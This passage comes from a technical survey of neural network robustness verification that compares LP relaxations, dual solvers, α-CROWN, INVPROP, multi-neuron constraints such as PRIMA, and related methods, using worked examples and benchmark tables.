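| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 13.39% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 57.29% |

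For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL lowers the upper bound from 71.34% to 61.59%, which closes less than a fifth of the gap to PGD. Undiscovered adversarial examples can explain only part of the remaining gap, because the mixed-integer solver lowers the upper bound to 34.37%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust even though LP-ALL cannot certify them.

ADV-MLP-A has only one hidden layer, so its layer bounds are exact for both methods. The improvement from 67.50% to 60.14% therefore comes entirely from solving the final linear program exactly. Even with exact layer bounds and an exact solution, LP-ALL fails to certify robust images that make up at least 29% of the test set.

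The limit matters much less for the LPD networks. At ε = 0.1, LP-ALL is less than three percentage points above the true robust error, and at ε = 0.3 it is 0.32 points above, compared with 7 points for LP-GREEDY. Salman and colleagues consider the gain at large radii less useful because the networks are already inaccurate there; the one trained for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images. They also note that the limit need not be an obstacle if training can produce networks for which the relaxation is accurate.

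### The gap in certified radius

The second experiment measured the largest certified radius on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. PGD gave an upper limit on the true safe radius. The table shows averages for some of the networks.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | NOR | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
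| MNIST, small convolutional | ADV | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LPD | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100 | ADV | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | ADV | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | NOR | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LPD | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 |

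Salman and colleagues put the gap between the PGD and certified radii at a factor of 1.5 to 5 for MNIST networks with NOR or ADV training, below 1.5 for LPD networks, and 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. LP-GREEDY exceeded the first range on one deep convolutional network, where its average certified radius was 0.0061, a seventh of the 0.0433 found by PGD. With LP-ALL, the factor on that network was about 5.

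LP-LAST and LP-ALL differ only in their layer bounds, so comparing them isolates the effect of those bounds. In the network with nine hidden layers, solving the final program exactly raises the average radius by 6%, and using the solver for the layer bounds as well raises it by another 30%. In the network with two hidden layers, better layer bounds make no visible difference, but the search for the radius had a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, so it could have missed small gains.

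These results show that the layer bounds matter more in a deep network, but that improving them within the limit isn't enough. In the nine-layer network, LP-ALL's radius is only 22% of PGD's. Some of that gap may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples, and ten images are a small sample. The robust-error results are stronger evidence because the mixed-integer solver proved that many of the uncertified images are robust.

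### Solving the dual without a linear programming package

General solvers treat the program as a large list of inequalities and make little use of the network's structure. A specialised dual solver can instead use matrix products and convolutions, which run efficiently on GPUs. Salman and colleagues also recommend solving the dual for activations such as tanh, because the smallest convex region containing the activation's curve may have edges with no simple formula.

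De Palma and colleagues use a method called Lagrangian decomposition. They give each pre-activation two copies: hᴬ, which comes from the preceding linear layer, and hᴮ, which enters the ReLU. The two copies should be equal, and a multiplier ρ penalises any difference. The dual function is

q(ρ) = min [ f + Σ ρ(hᴮ − hᴬ) ],

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons. Once ρ is fixed, the layers no longer share variables and the solver can minimise over each separately. The input layer requires minimising a linear function over the norm ball. For each unstable ReLU, the solver only has to compare the triangle's three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

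Take the small network with its original margin, f = 1 − a3, and interval layer bounds. If all multipliers are 0, the minimum is at a3 = 1.5 and q is −0.5, the interval bound. Now let ρ be 0.375 for h3 and 0.1875 for h1 and h2. The three parts of the minimum are then

- 0.0625 for the third neuron and the margin,
- 0.1875 for the first two neurons and the linear layer after them,
- −0.375 for the input.

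They add up to −0.125, the optimum of the linear program. Halving all the multipliers gives −0.3125, a looser but still valid bound.

The solver improves the multipliers by adding a small multiple of hᴮ − hᴬ to each ρ, with hᴬ and hᴮ taken at the current minimum. It can start from CROWN's bound, since one backward pass gives multipliers for which q equals that bound. De Palma and colleagues also developed a proximal version, which adds a squared penalty for disagreement between the copies. The penalty makes each subproblem smoother and lets the solver calculate the best step size exactly.

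The earlier dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same optimum as the decomposition. For any given multipliers on the linear equations, though, the decomposition's bound is at least as tight, whatever multipliers the older dual uses on the activations. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds in the same time, and the proximal version gave still tighter ones on average.

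These solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Whether the tighter bounds justify the extra time depends on the use. De Palma and colleagues tested several methods of computing the final bound inside a branch-and-bound verifier, using the three networks and 300 properties described in the previous section. The entries below give the average time per property, counting a timeout as one hour, and the share of properties that timed out.

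| Method for the final bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Exact linear program (Gurobi) | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

The exact solver needed the fewest subproblems, averaging 848 for Deep compared with 18,140 for the proximal method, but it spent too long on each one. CROWN and Wong–Kolter bounds took very little time but were too loose. Solving the linear program approximately worked best, though part of the advantage came from hardware, because the dual methods ran on a GPU while Gurobi, a commercial solver, ran on six processor cores.

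### Tightening the layer bounds by optimisation

A dual solver can also improve the layer bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest replacing the margin with a single neuron's value, running the solver for as long as time allows, and using the result in later calculations. General optimisation software has long used the same idea, known as optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT). OBBT, which LP-ALL carries out with linear programs, minimises and maximises each variable over the constraints and takes the results as the variable's new bounds.

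Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, pass the convex relaxation barrier by using mixed-integer programs instead. They represent an unstable ReLU by

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ uz, a ≤ h − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

The neuron is off when z is 0 and on when z is 1. Allowing z to take any value between 0 and 1 gives back the triangle. The first upper limit requires z ≥ a/u, and since l is negative, substituting this into the second gives a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l). The exact problem therefore differs from the linear program only in requiring z to be an integer.

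For the small network, maximising h3 with integer values for z1 and z2 gives the true upper bound, −0.5. This shows that the third neuron is always off, so the verifier certifies the margin 0.4 − a3, which LP-ALL could not. Constraints that jointly cover several neurons can also tighten the bounds past the limit, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that any further tightening must use these integer variables is too strong.

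Mixed-integer programs for neurons in late layers become too hard to solve. The rolling-horizon method therefore includes only the last few layers before the neuron and replaces the earlier layers with the bounds already computed. With a horizon of two linear layers, the calculation for h3 reaches back to the input and gives −0.5. With a horizon of one, it would use only 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ a2 ≤ 2 and give 1.5. The method stops working on a neuron once it has proved it stable, and it limits each program to 30 seconds. If time runs out, the solver's current bound is still valid.

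Zhao and colleagues tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Each ReLU layer had 256 neurons. They computed the layer bounds by different methods, then gave the bounds to the same mixed-integer solver for the final decision, with a limit of 20 minutes in total. The table shows averages over 85 problems. "Final LP bound" is the bound from relaxing the final problem to a linear program.

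| Layer bounds | Unstable neurons | Width of bounds | Final LP bound | Decided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | −1,169 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | −578 | 61 | 346 s |
| OBBT, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 202 s |
| OBBT, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 155 s |

The final linear program has the same form in every row, so differences in its results come from the layer bounds. The rolling horizon gives slightly narrower layer bounds on average than full OBBT, probably because the solver makes more progress on its smaller programs in 30 seconds, but the rolling horizon's final LP bound is looser. It decided one more problem than full OBBT and took about a quarter less time.

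The horizon must be long enough. On one problem, the method proved no neurons stable in the third and fourth ReLU layers with a horizon of two layers, but with a horizon of three it proved almost as many stable as full OBBT did. The method decided this problem within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had decided. The time limit also matters, because without it, tightening the bounds for those two layers took more than four hours.

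The running times understate the computation involved. The OBBT methods requested 512 processor threads, and the rolling-horizon method spent an average of 90 seconds tightening bounds, which is up to 13 hours of thread time per problem. α-CROWN needed about 5 seconds on one GPU. With a short time budget, the faster methods decided more problems. The experiment did not include LP-ALL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over α-CROWN an exact linear program would have achieved without integer variables.

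## Optimising the layer bounds together with the final bound

Mixed-integer programs give very tight layer bounds, but they can take hours of processor time for a single image. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Complete*, tightens the layer bounds using only back-substitution and gradients. CROWN picks each neuron's lower slope by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches the valid range from 0 to 1 for a better one.

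### Gradient ascent on the slopes

For given slopes, back-substitution ends with a linear function L(x, α) that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over the ball has a closed form, so the task is to find

max over α in [0, 1] of min over x in the ball of L(x, α).

Equation 9 in the paper by Xu and colleagues has a minimum over α instead of a maximum. This must be a mistake, because the minimum would select the loosest of the valid bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has the maximum.

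Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix products, so deep learning software can compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope. Each iteration runs back-substitution, moves the slopes slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. This is projected gradient ascent, which PGD attacks also use, but here it adjusts the slopes instead of the input. It may stop at a local optimum, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because any slopes in [0, 1] give a valid bound. As Le and colleagues note, T steps require T full backward passes, and with T = 0 the method reduces to DeepPoly. Xu and colleagues found that on a GPU the method could still be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

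If the layer bounds stay fixed, the slopes act as the dual variables in the linear program of the previous section. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes then give exactly the program's optimum, so optimising the slopes can replace the solver but can't give a tighter bound.

α-CROWN can do better because it recomputes the layer bounds from the slopes at every step. A neuron's l and u come from backward passes of their own, which also use lower lines in the earlier layers. A better slope in the first layer can therefore narrow [l, u] in the second, which shrinks the triangle there and raises the final bound. A linear program can't make this adjustment, because the triangle's upper edge has slope u/(u − l), and treating l and u as variables would make the constraint nonlinear.

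### A certificate that the fixed program misses

Let the margin of the small network be f = 0.7 + 0.5x1 − a3. Since a3 is always 0, the true minimum is 0.2, at x1 = −1. If the first two neurons share the lower slope α, back-substitution gives h3 ≥ −2.5 − 2α and, as before, h3 ≤ x1 − 0.5 ≤ 0.5. Drawing the upper line for a3 between these bounds and substituting back to the input gives

f ≥ 0.2 − (1 + 2α)/(6 + 4α).

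| Lower slope α | Lower bound on h3 | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN's choice) | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.05 |
| 0 | −2.5 | 0.033 |

With h3 ≥ −4.5, even an exact linear program returns −0.1, at the input (−1, 0), where the triangles allow a1 = a2 = 0.5 and a3 = 0.3. The final backward pass uses only upper lines, so the slopes affect the result only through the earlier pass that bounds h3. At α = 1 the derivative of the bound on f with respect to α is −0.08, so gradient ascent lowers α. The bound becomes positive once α falls below 1/6.

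At α = 0, α-CROWN gives the same bound as LP-ALL without using a solver. It cannot give a tighter one. Using the interval bound h3 ≥ −2.5 would also have worked in this network, but interval bounds would rarely be enough in a deep one.

Xu and colleagues plotted the same effect on a trained network over 200 iterations. At the start, a linear program using CROWN-style layer bounds gave a much tighter result than back-substitution with the same bounds. α-CROWN's result soon became tighter than that linear program's. A second linear program, using the optimised layer bounds, was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN, which suggests that the search had nearly found the best slopes for those bounds.

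The plot shows only one case, but an ablation in their complete verifier also supports the method. On the Deep network from the earlier sections, verification took an average of 2,855 seconds with linear programs, 2,999 with unoptimised bounds computed in parallel batches, and 287 with optimised bounds computed one subproblem at a time.

Even so, α-CROWN's layer bounds were much wider than those from integer programs in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

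### Sharing slopes and keeping the best bounds

The slopes that give the best lower bound on one neuron may be poor for its upper bound or for another neuron. Ideally, each layer bound would have its own set of slopes for all the layers before it. With L layers of d neurons, this requires on the order of L²d² variables. Wang and colleagues let all neurons of a layer share one set, which reduces the number to the order of L²d. For six hidden layers of 500 unstable neurons, the layer bounds would need 7.5 million slopes without sharing and 15,000 with it. However, shared slopes cannot be optimised separately for each neuron in a layer.

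LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, optimise only the final bound. Its gradient also reaches the slopes used to compute the layer bounds l and u, because the final bound depends on the lines, which depend on l and u, which depend on those slopes. They decided against adding a term for narrow layer bounds to the objective, since the two goals can conflict and would need to be weighted for each network.

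With this choice, a step that improves the final bound may loosen some layer bounds, which can make more neurons unstable later. Luna therefore keeps the tightest bound found so far for each neuron, which is safe because every earlier bound was also valid. Replacing the current bound with the stored one would give the slopes used to compute the current bound a zero gradient, so the optimiser could no longer improve them. Luna instead uses the stored value in the calculation and the current bound's gradient in the update.

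LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 competition benchmarks, running both for 20 iterations on a GPU. Luna's average output range was narrower on six benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly wider on one. The largest difference was about 10%, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast.

Joint optimisation is now routine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both list it among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition.

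### Assuming a violation and working backwards

So far, every layer bound has had to hold on the whole ball. But a verifier only has to determine whether some input in the ball has f ≤ 0. It can add f ≤ 0 as a constraint and compute layer bounds that need to hold only for inputs satisfying it. If the bounds contradict each other, no such input exists and the network is robust on the ball.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) builds this idea into back-substitution. Its method, INVPROP, bounds h + γf instead of h, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Every violating input has f ≤ 0, so h ≥ h + γf there, and a lower bound on h + γf is also a lower bound on h at those inputs. Gradient ascent adjusts γ together with the slopes, and setting γ = 0 gives α-CROWN.

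LP-ALL could not certify the margin f = 0.4 − a3 in the previous section. For the same margin, INVPROP can start from LP-ALL's layer bounds, which are [−2, 2] for h1 and h2 and [−2.5, 0.5] for h3.

1. The upper line for a3 is (h3 + 2.5)/6. With γ = 6, h3 + 6(0.4 − a3) ≥ h3 + 2.4 − (h3 + 2.5) = −0.1. A violating input therefore has h3 in [−0.1, 0.5].
2. The new upper line for a3 is (h3 + 0.1)/1.2. A violation needs a3 ≥ 0.4 and hence h3 ≥ 0.38. Since h3 ≤ x1 − 0.5, this requires x1 ≥ 0.88, so h1 and h2 are both at least −0.12.
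3. With h1 and h2 in [−0.12, 2], their new upper lines give h3 ≤ −0.38. This contradicts step 1, so no violating input exists.

INVPROP certifies a margin that LP-ALL cannot, although it still relaxes each ReLU separately. This is possible because the limit on single-neuron relaxations applies to bounds that hold on the whole ball, and INVPROP's bounds hold only where f ≤ 0.

Ordinary back-substitution can bound the layers once, in order. One pass is not enough in this example because the bound on h3 tightened those on h1 and h2, which then tightened the bound on h3 again. INVPROP therefore sweeps through the layers repeatedly until the result stops improving.

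The largest gain was on a control problem that required enclosing all states from which a system would hit an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for the best earlier method, and took 18 seconds to compute instead of 43. The repeated sweeps narrowed the layer bounds by two orders of magnitude.

The gains were much smaller for robustness. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested 50 images on each of four MNIST networks. The number of verified images rose from 149 to 154 out of 200. DeepSRGR, an older method that imposes the same output condition through a linear programming solver, verified 133 and took between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per image on average. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN solved 48 of the 116 problems that remained after an easy first round, and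 54 when INVPROP was added.

The difference probably arises because the control problem starts from a huge set of inputs, so ordinary layer bounds are almost uninformative and most of the information comes from the output condition. A small norm ball, by contrast, already gives fairly tight bounds. Repeated sweeps over every layer also take a lot of computation in deep networks, and for the object detector Kotha and colleagues applied the output condition only to the last two hidden layers.

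### Estimating the bounds by sampling

Marzari and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove layer bounds. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces l and u with the sampled ranges described earlier, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

The earlier figure of 4,603 samples comes from the chance that n random inputs all miss the 0.1% of inputs that give a neuron its highest values. This chance is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 4,603. The same holds for the lowest values, whatever the network.

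This works very well in the small network. The recorded maximum of h3 would typically be only about 0.001 below the true value of −0.5, so the third neuron would correctly count as always off. But the calculation does not determine how far the exceptional inputs exceed the range. Marzari and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, to bound the distance between the sampled and true extremes.

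The exceptions can also add up. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 2,000 layer bounds. If each fails on a different 0.1% of the inputs, there may be no input for which all of them hold. A statement about single neurons therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the final bound.

Marzari and colleagues report that, at a confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified radii up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic verifier, and up to 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing, which certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier. They present PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal verification for problems that exact tools fail to resolve.

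### Choosing which bounds to refine

Most hidden neurons have little influence on whether a proof succeeds, so a verifier can save time by refining only the important ones. Zhou and colleagues do this in Clip-and-Verify, whose complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual neurons during branch and bound. For each unstable neuron they compute the score

−ul/(u − l) · max(0, −A).

The first factor is the largest vertical gap in the neuron's triangle. A is the neuron's average coefficient in the linear lower bound on the output. If A is positive, the score is zero, because the bound then uses the lower line, which has no constant term. In the small network with margin 0.7 + 0.5x1 − a3 and h3 in [−4.5, 0.5], the third neuron scores 0.45 and the first two score 0.1 each. The score therefore selects h3, the only neuron whose bounds can still improve.

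Zhou and colleagues refine a chosen neuron using a multiplier, much as INVPROP does. Suppose the neuron's stored lower bound is w·x + v and the inputs in the current subproblem satisfy g·x + d ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum of (w + βg)·x + v + βd over the input box is a valid lower bound. This minimum is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where a coefficient of x changes sign. Sorting the breakpoints gives the best β exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. On a collision-avoidance problem, this took 2.8 milliseconds per call, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver that reached similar accuracy after ten iterations.

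The table compares selection rules on two benchmarks of larger image classifiers. Each entry gives the average time and number of subproblems per problem.

| Neurons refined per layer | Selection | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | random | 16.3 s, 485 | 26.2 s, 907 |
| 10 | score | 16.2 s, 388 | 26.1 s, 726 |
| 20 | random | 18.1 s, 381 | 29.1 s, 712 |
| 20 | widest bounds | 17.2 s, 365 | 27.7 s, 682 |
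| 20 | score | 15.1 s, 342 | 24.3 s, 640 |
| all | none | 22.7 s, 278 | 36.5 s, 521 |

Refining every neuron led to the fewest subproblems but took 50% longer than refining the 20 with the highest scores. With only ten neurons per layer, the choice made almost no difference to the time.

On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, refining 20 neurons per layer raised the number of verified images from 84 to 86. Zhou and colleagues write that selecting neurons also cut the time on this network by up to 19%, but their table shows an increase from 4.20 to 4.24 seconds. Refining all neurons took 8.23 seconds.

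Refining only selected neurons doesn't always save time. On lsnc, a control benchmark, the total time fell steadily as the share of refined neurons grew, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all of them. The networks are small, so each refinement is probably quick.

Verifiers originally used this score to decide which ReLU to split in branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* uses such scores to pick the few neurons that get joint constraints. The reasoning is that a neuron worth splitting is one whose separate relaxation is too loose.

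## Constraints that cover several neurons at once

A single-neuron relaxation ignores the fact that neurons in one layer share their inputs, so it lets all of them take their worst values together. In the small network, the two triangles allow a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2. Checking the four corners of the diamond of possible pairs (h1, h2), as in the discussion of geometric loss, proves a constraint on the pair that is tighter by 1:

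a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1.

This pair constraint gives h3 ≤ −0.5, so a verifier that adds it can certify the margin 0.4 − a3. The best bound on that margin from triangles was −0.1.

Checking every corner works only because there are two inputs. The ball around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so practical methods handle a small piece of the network at a time. Some cover a single ReLU together with all the values that feed into it, while others cover small groups of ReLUs from the same layer.

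### One ReLU with all its inputs

The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to its pre-activation h. But h is a weighted sum w·x + b of many inputs, which in deeper layers are the previous layer's outputs, and relating the ReLU's output to the individual inputs x_i gives a tighter region. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes exactly the smallest such convex region, assuming only that each input lies in a known interval.

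Let p_i be the end of the interval for x_i at which w_i·x_i is smallest, and q_i the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at p_i and all others are at q_i. Besides a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h, the region needs the inequality

a ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − p_i) + ℓ(I) · (x_j − p_j)/(q_j − p_j), with the sum over i in I,

for every set I and further input j such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding j to I makes ℓ negative.

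For a1 in the small network, ℓ is 2 when I is empty, 0 when I contains one input and −2 when it contains both. This leaves two inequalities, a1 ≤ x1 + 1 and a1 ≤ x2 + 1. The triangle's upper edge, 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, is their average, so it is never below the tighter of the two. For a2, the inequalities are a2 ≤ x1 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding a1 ≤ x2 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and again h3 ≤ −0.5, although each inequality involves only one of the two neurons. The pair constraint is still tighter at some inputs, such as (0, 0), where it limits a1 + a2 to 1 while the separate regions allow 2.

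The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, but a verifier needs only those that its current solution violates. To find the most violated one, it sorts the inputs by (x_i − p_i)/(q_i − p_i) and adds them to I, smallest first, as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The first input that would make it negative becomes j. Sorting n inputs takes about n log n steps, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time method.

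The worst point that LP-ALL found for the margin 0.4 − a3 had x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.5. For a1 the two fractions are 1 and 0.5, so x2 enters I and x1 becomes j. The resulting inequality, a1 ≤ x2 + 1, excludes the point because the right side is 1 there and a1 is 1.5. The same search for a2 gives a2 ≤ 1 − x2, and these two inequalities together are enough to certify the margin.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves again, for three rounds per bound. FastC2V uses back-substitution, which allows only one upper bound per neuron. After a backward pass, it reconstructs every neuron's value at the worst point in a forward pass, replaces the upper bounds that the search can improve there, and repeats the backward pass.

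These inequalities still need good layer bounds, because the formula computes the range of h from the input intervals alone, which amounts to interval arithmetic. For a3, with a1 and a2 in [0, 2], it gives a3 ≤ 0.75a1 and a3 ≤ 0.75a2. At a1 = a2 = 1.5 this allows a3 = 1.125, while the triangle based on h3 ≤ 0.5 allows only 0.5. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, found the same weakness in an earlier mixed-integer formulation by Anderson and colleagues, which leads to the same inequalities. They also keep the triangle constraints, because the formulation can be looser than the triangles without separate bounds on h.

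De Palma and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has one multiplier per inequality and therefore exponentially many. Their solver, Active Set, starts with the multipliers for the triangles and fixes all others at zero. The derivative of the bound with respect to a multiplier equals how much the current point violates its inequality. Searching for the most violated inequality therefore also finds the multiplier that would improve the bound fastest, and the solver adds such multipliers at intervals. Like the earlier dual solvers, it can stop at any time.

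Active Set needs more memory as the set grows. A second solver, Saddle Point, keeps memory proportional to the size of the network, but it restricts the multipliers, which may loosen the bounds somewhat. Both run on GPUs, and De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than a commercial solver's in about a tenth of the time.

### Groups of neurons in one layer

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced the verifier kPoly, which relaxes k ReLUs of a layer together, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019).

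1. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, use back-substitution to bound every sum of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, 8 for a pair and 26 for a triple.
3. Cut the region they describe into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of on and off. On each piece, all k ReLUs are linear.
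4. Compute the convex hull of the pieces, in the 2k dimensions of the group's pre-activations and outputs, and add its inequalities to the linear program.

For the first two neurons of the small network, step 2 gives the bounds [−2, 2] for both h1 + h2 = 2x1 and h1 − h2 = 2x2. These bounds describe the diamond of possible pairs exactly. Step 4 then produces 2a1 + 2a2 − h1 − h2 ≤ 2, the pair constraint from the start of this section.

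On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, its sides shrank much less than its volume. On average, each side was about 5 times shorter with pairs than with triangles, and about 8 times shorter with triples.

Computing the convex hull in step 4 is the bottleneck. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard algorithm takes several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs, while its own verifier, also called PRIMA, takes less than 50 milliseconds. The verifier adds the ReLU outputs one at a time, so each step only joins two regions in a few dimensions. It also approximates each hull in a way that can enlarge the region but never cuts off a possible value. The approximation is exact in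 up to three dimensions.

PRIMA uses this speed to process many small groups, because larger ones gave less improvement for the same computation. In kPoly, each neuron belongs to a single group, so a group of three captures its relationship with only two others. PRIMA's groups overlap, and it can handle up to a hundred times as many groups as kPoly. All of PRIMA's reported experiments use groups of three.

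The method also works for curved activation functions. PRIMA cuts each neuron's interval in two and bounds the curve by two lines on each part. On a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, it certified 52 of 98 correctly classified images, while DeepPoly certified 18. PRIMA took 183 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepPoly.

### Certified images and running times

The table compares these methods on the first 1,000 test images. "LP" solves the linear program with triangle relaxations for every layer bound, as LP-ALL does. Each method's entry gives the number of images certified and the average time per image, and the last column gives the number of images that withstood attack. The times come from different machines, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

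| Network | DeepPoly | LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 160, 0.7 s | 201, 51 s | 279, 9 s | 429, 137 s | 441, 307 s | 510, 159 s | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 182, 1.4 s | 223, 386 s | 269, 19 s | 384, 759 s | 369, 171 s | 428, 301 s | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 292, 2.4 s | 344, 218 s | 477, 25 s | 601, 403 s | 574, 187 s | 690, 224 s | 901 |
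| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 259, 5.6 s | 307, 2,825 s | 392, 57 s | 528, 3,451 s | 506, 464 s | 624, 395 s | 911 |
| MNIST, convolutional, DiffAI | 652, 7 s | 743, 25 s | 691, 16 s | 771, 102 s | 736, 40 s | 775, 11 s | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, PGD | 359, 3 s | 373, 38 s | 390, 15 s | 398, 105 s | 399, 86 s | 446, 13 s | 482 |

With one well-chosen upper bound per neuron, FastC2V certified more images than a linear program that solved the triangle relaxation exactly, on every network except the one trained with DiffAI. FastC2V was also always faster.

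On the first network, PRIMA closed about half the gap between the linear program and the attack limit. Part of this gain probably comes from better layer bounds, because on fully connected networks PRIMA also tightens these bounds with linear programs and, in the second ReLU layer, with mixed-integer programs.

Branch and bound was already a strong competitor by 2021. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, β-CROWN certified 462 images and PRIMA certified 446, though β-CROWN took twice as long. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, each tested on 100 images, PRIMA certified 57 images to β-CROWN's 43 on the first and 43 to β-CROWN's 46 on the second. β-CROWN ran entirely on a GPU, while PRIMA's linear programming solver ran on a CPU.

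For larger problems, PRIMA's gains were modest. One example is a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts steering angles from camera images. At ε = 2/255, GPUPoly confined the predicted angle to a range 19.6° wide on average, and PRIMA narrowed this to 16.5°. At half that radius, PRIMA took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for GPUPoly.

### Constraints for a few selected neurons

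Chiu and colleagues list group constraints among the current ways to tighten linear relaxations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* tries to reduce the computation these constraints require by applying them to only two or three neurons at a time. The method, PMNR, scores each unstable neuron by estimating how wide the output range remains in each of the neuron's cases. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and the highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

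PMNR tries four combinations of coefficients for two neurons and 20 for three. For each combination, it uses gradient steps like INVPROP's to search for the tightest constant that keeps the inequality valid. It repeats this for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest constant, which is valid in all cases. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the layer bounds. PMNR can then select neurons again, for up to ten rounds in the experiments.

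In the experiments, PMNR replaced DeepPoly in Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, but only for the initial layer bounds. The table shows how many queries Marabou decided, as either "robust" or "not robust", within the limit of 235 minutes per query.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
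| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

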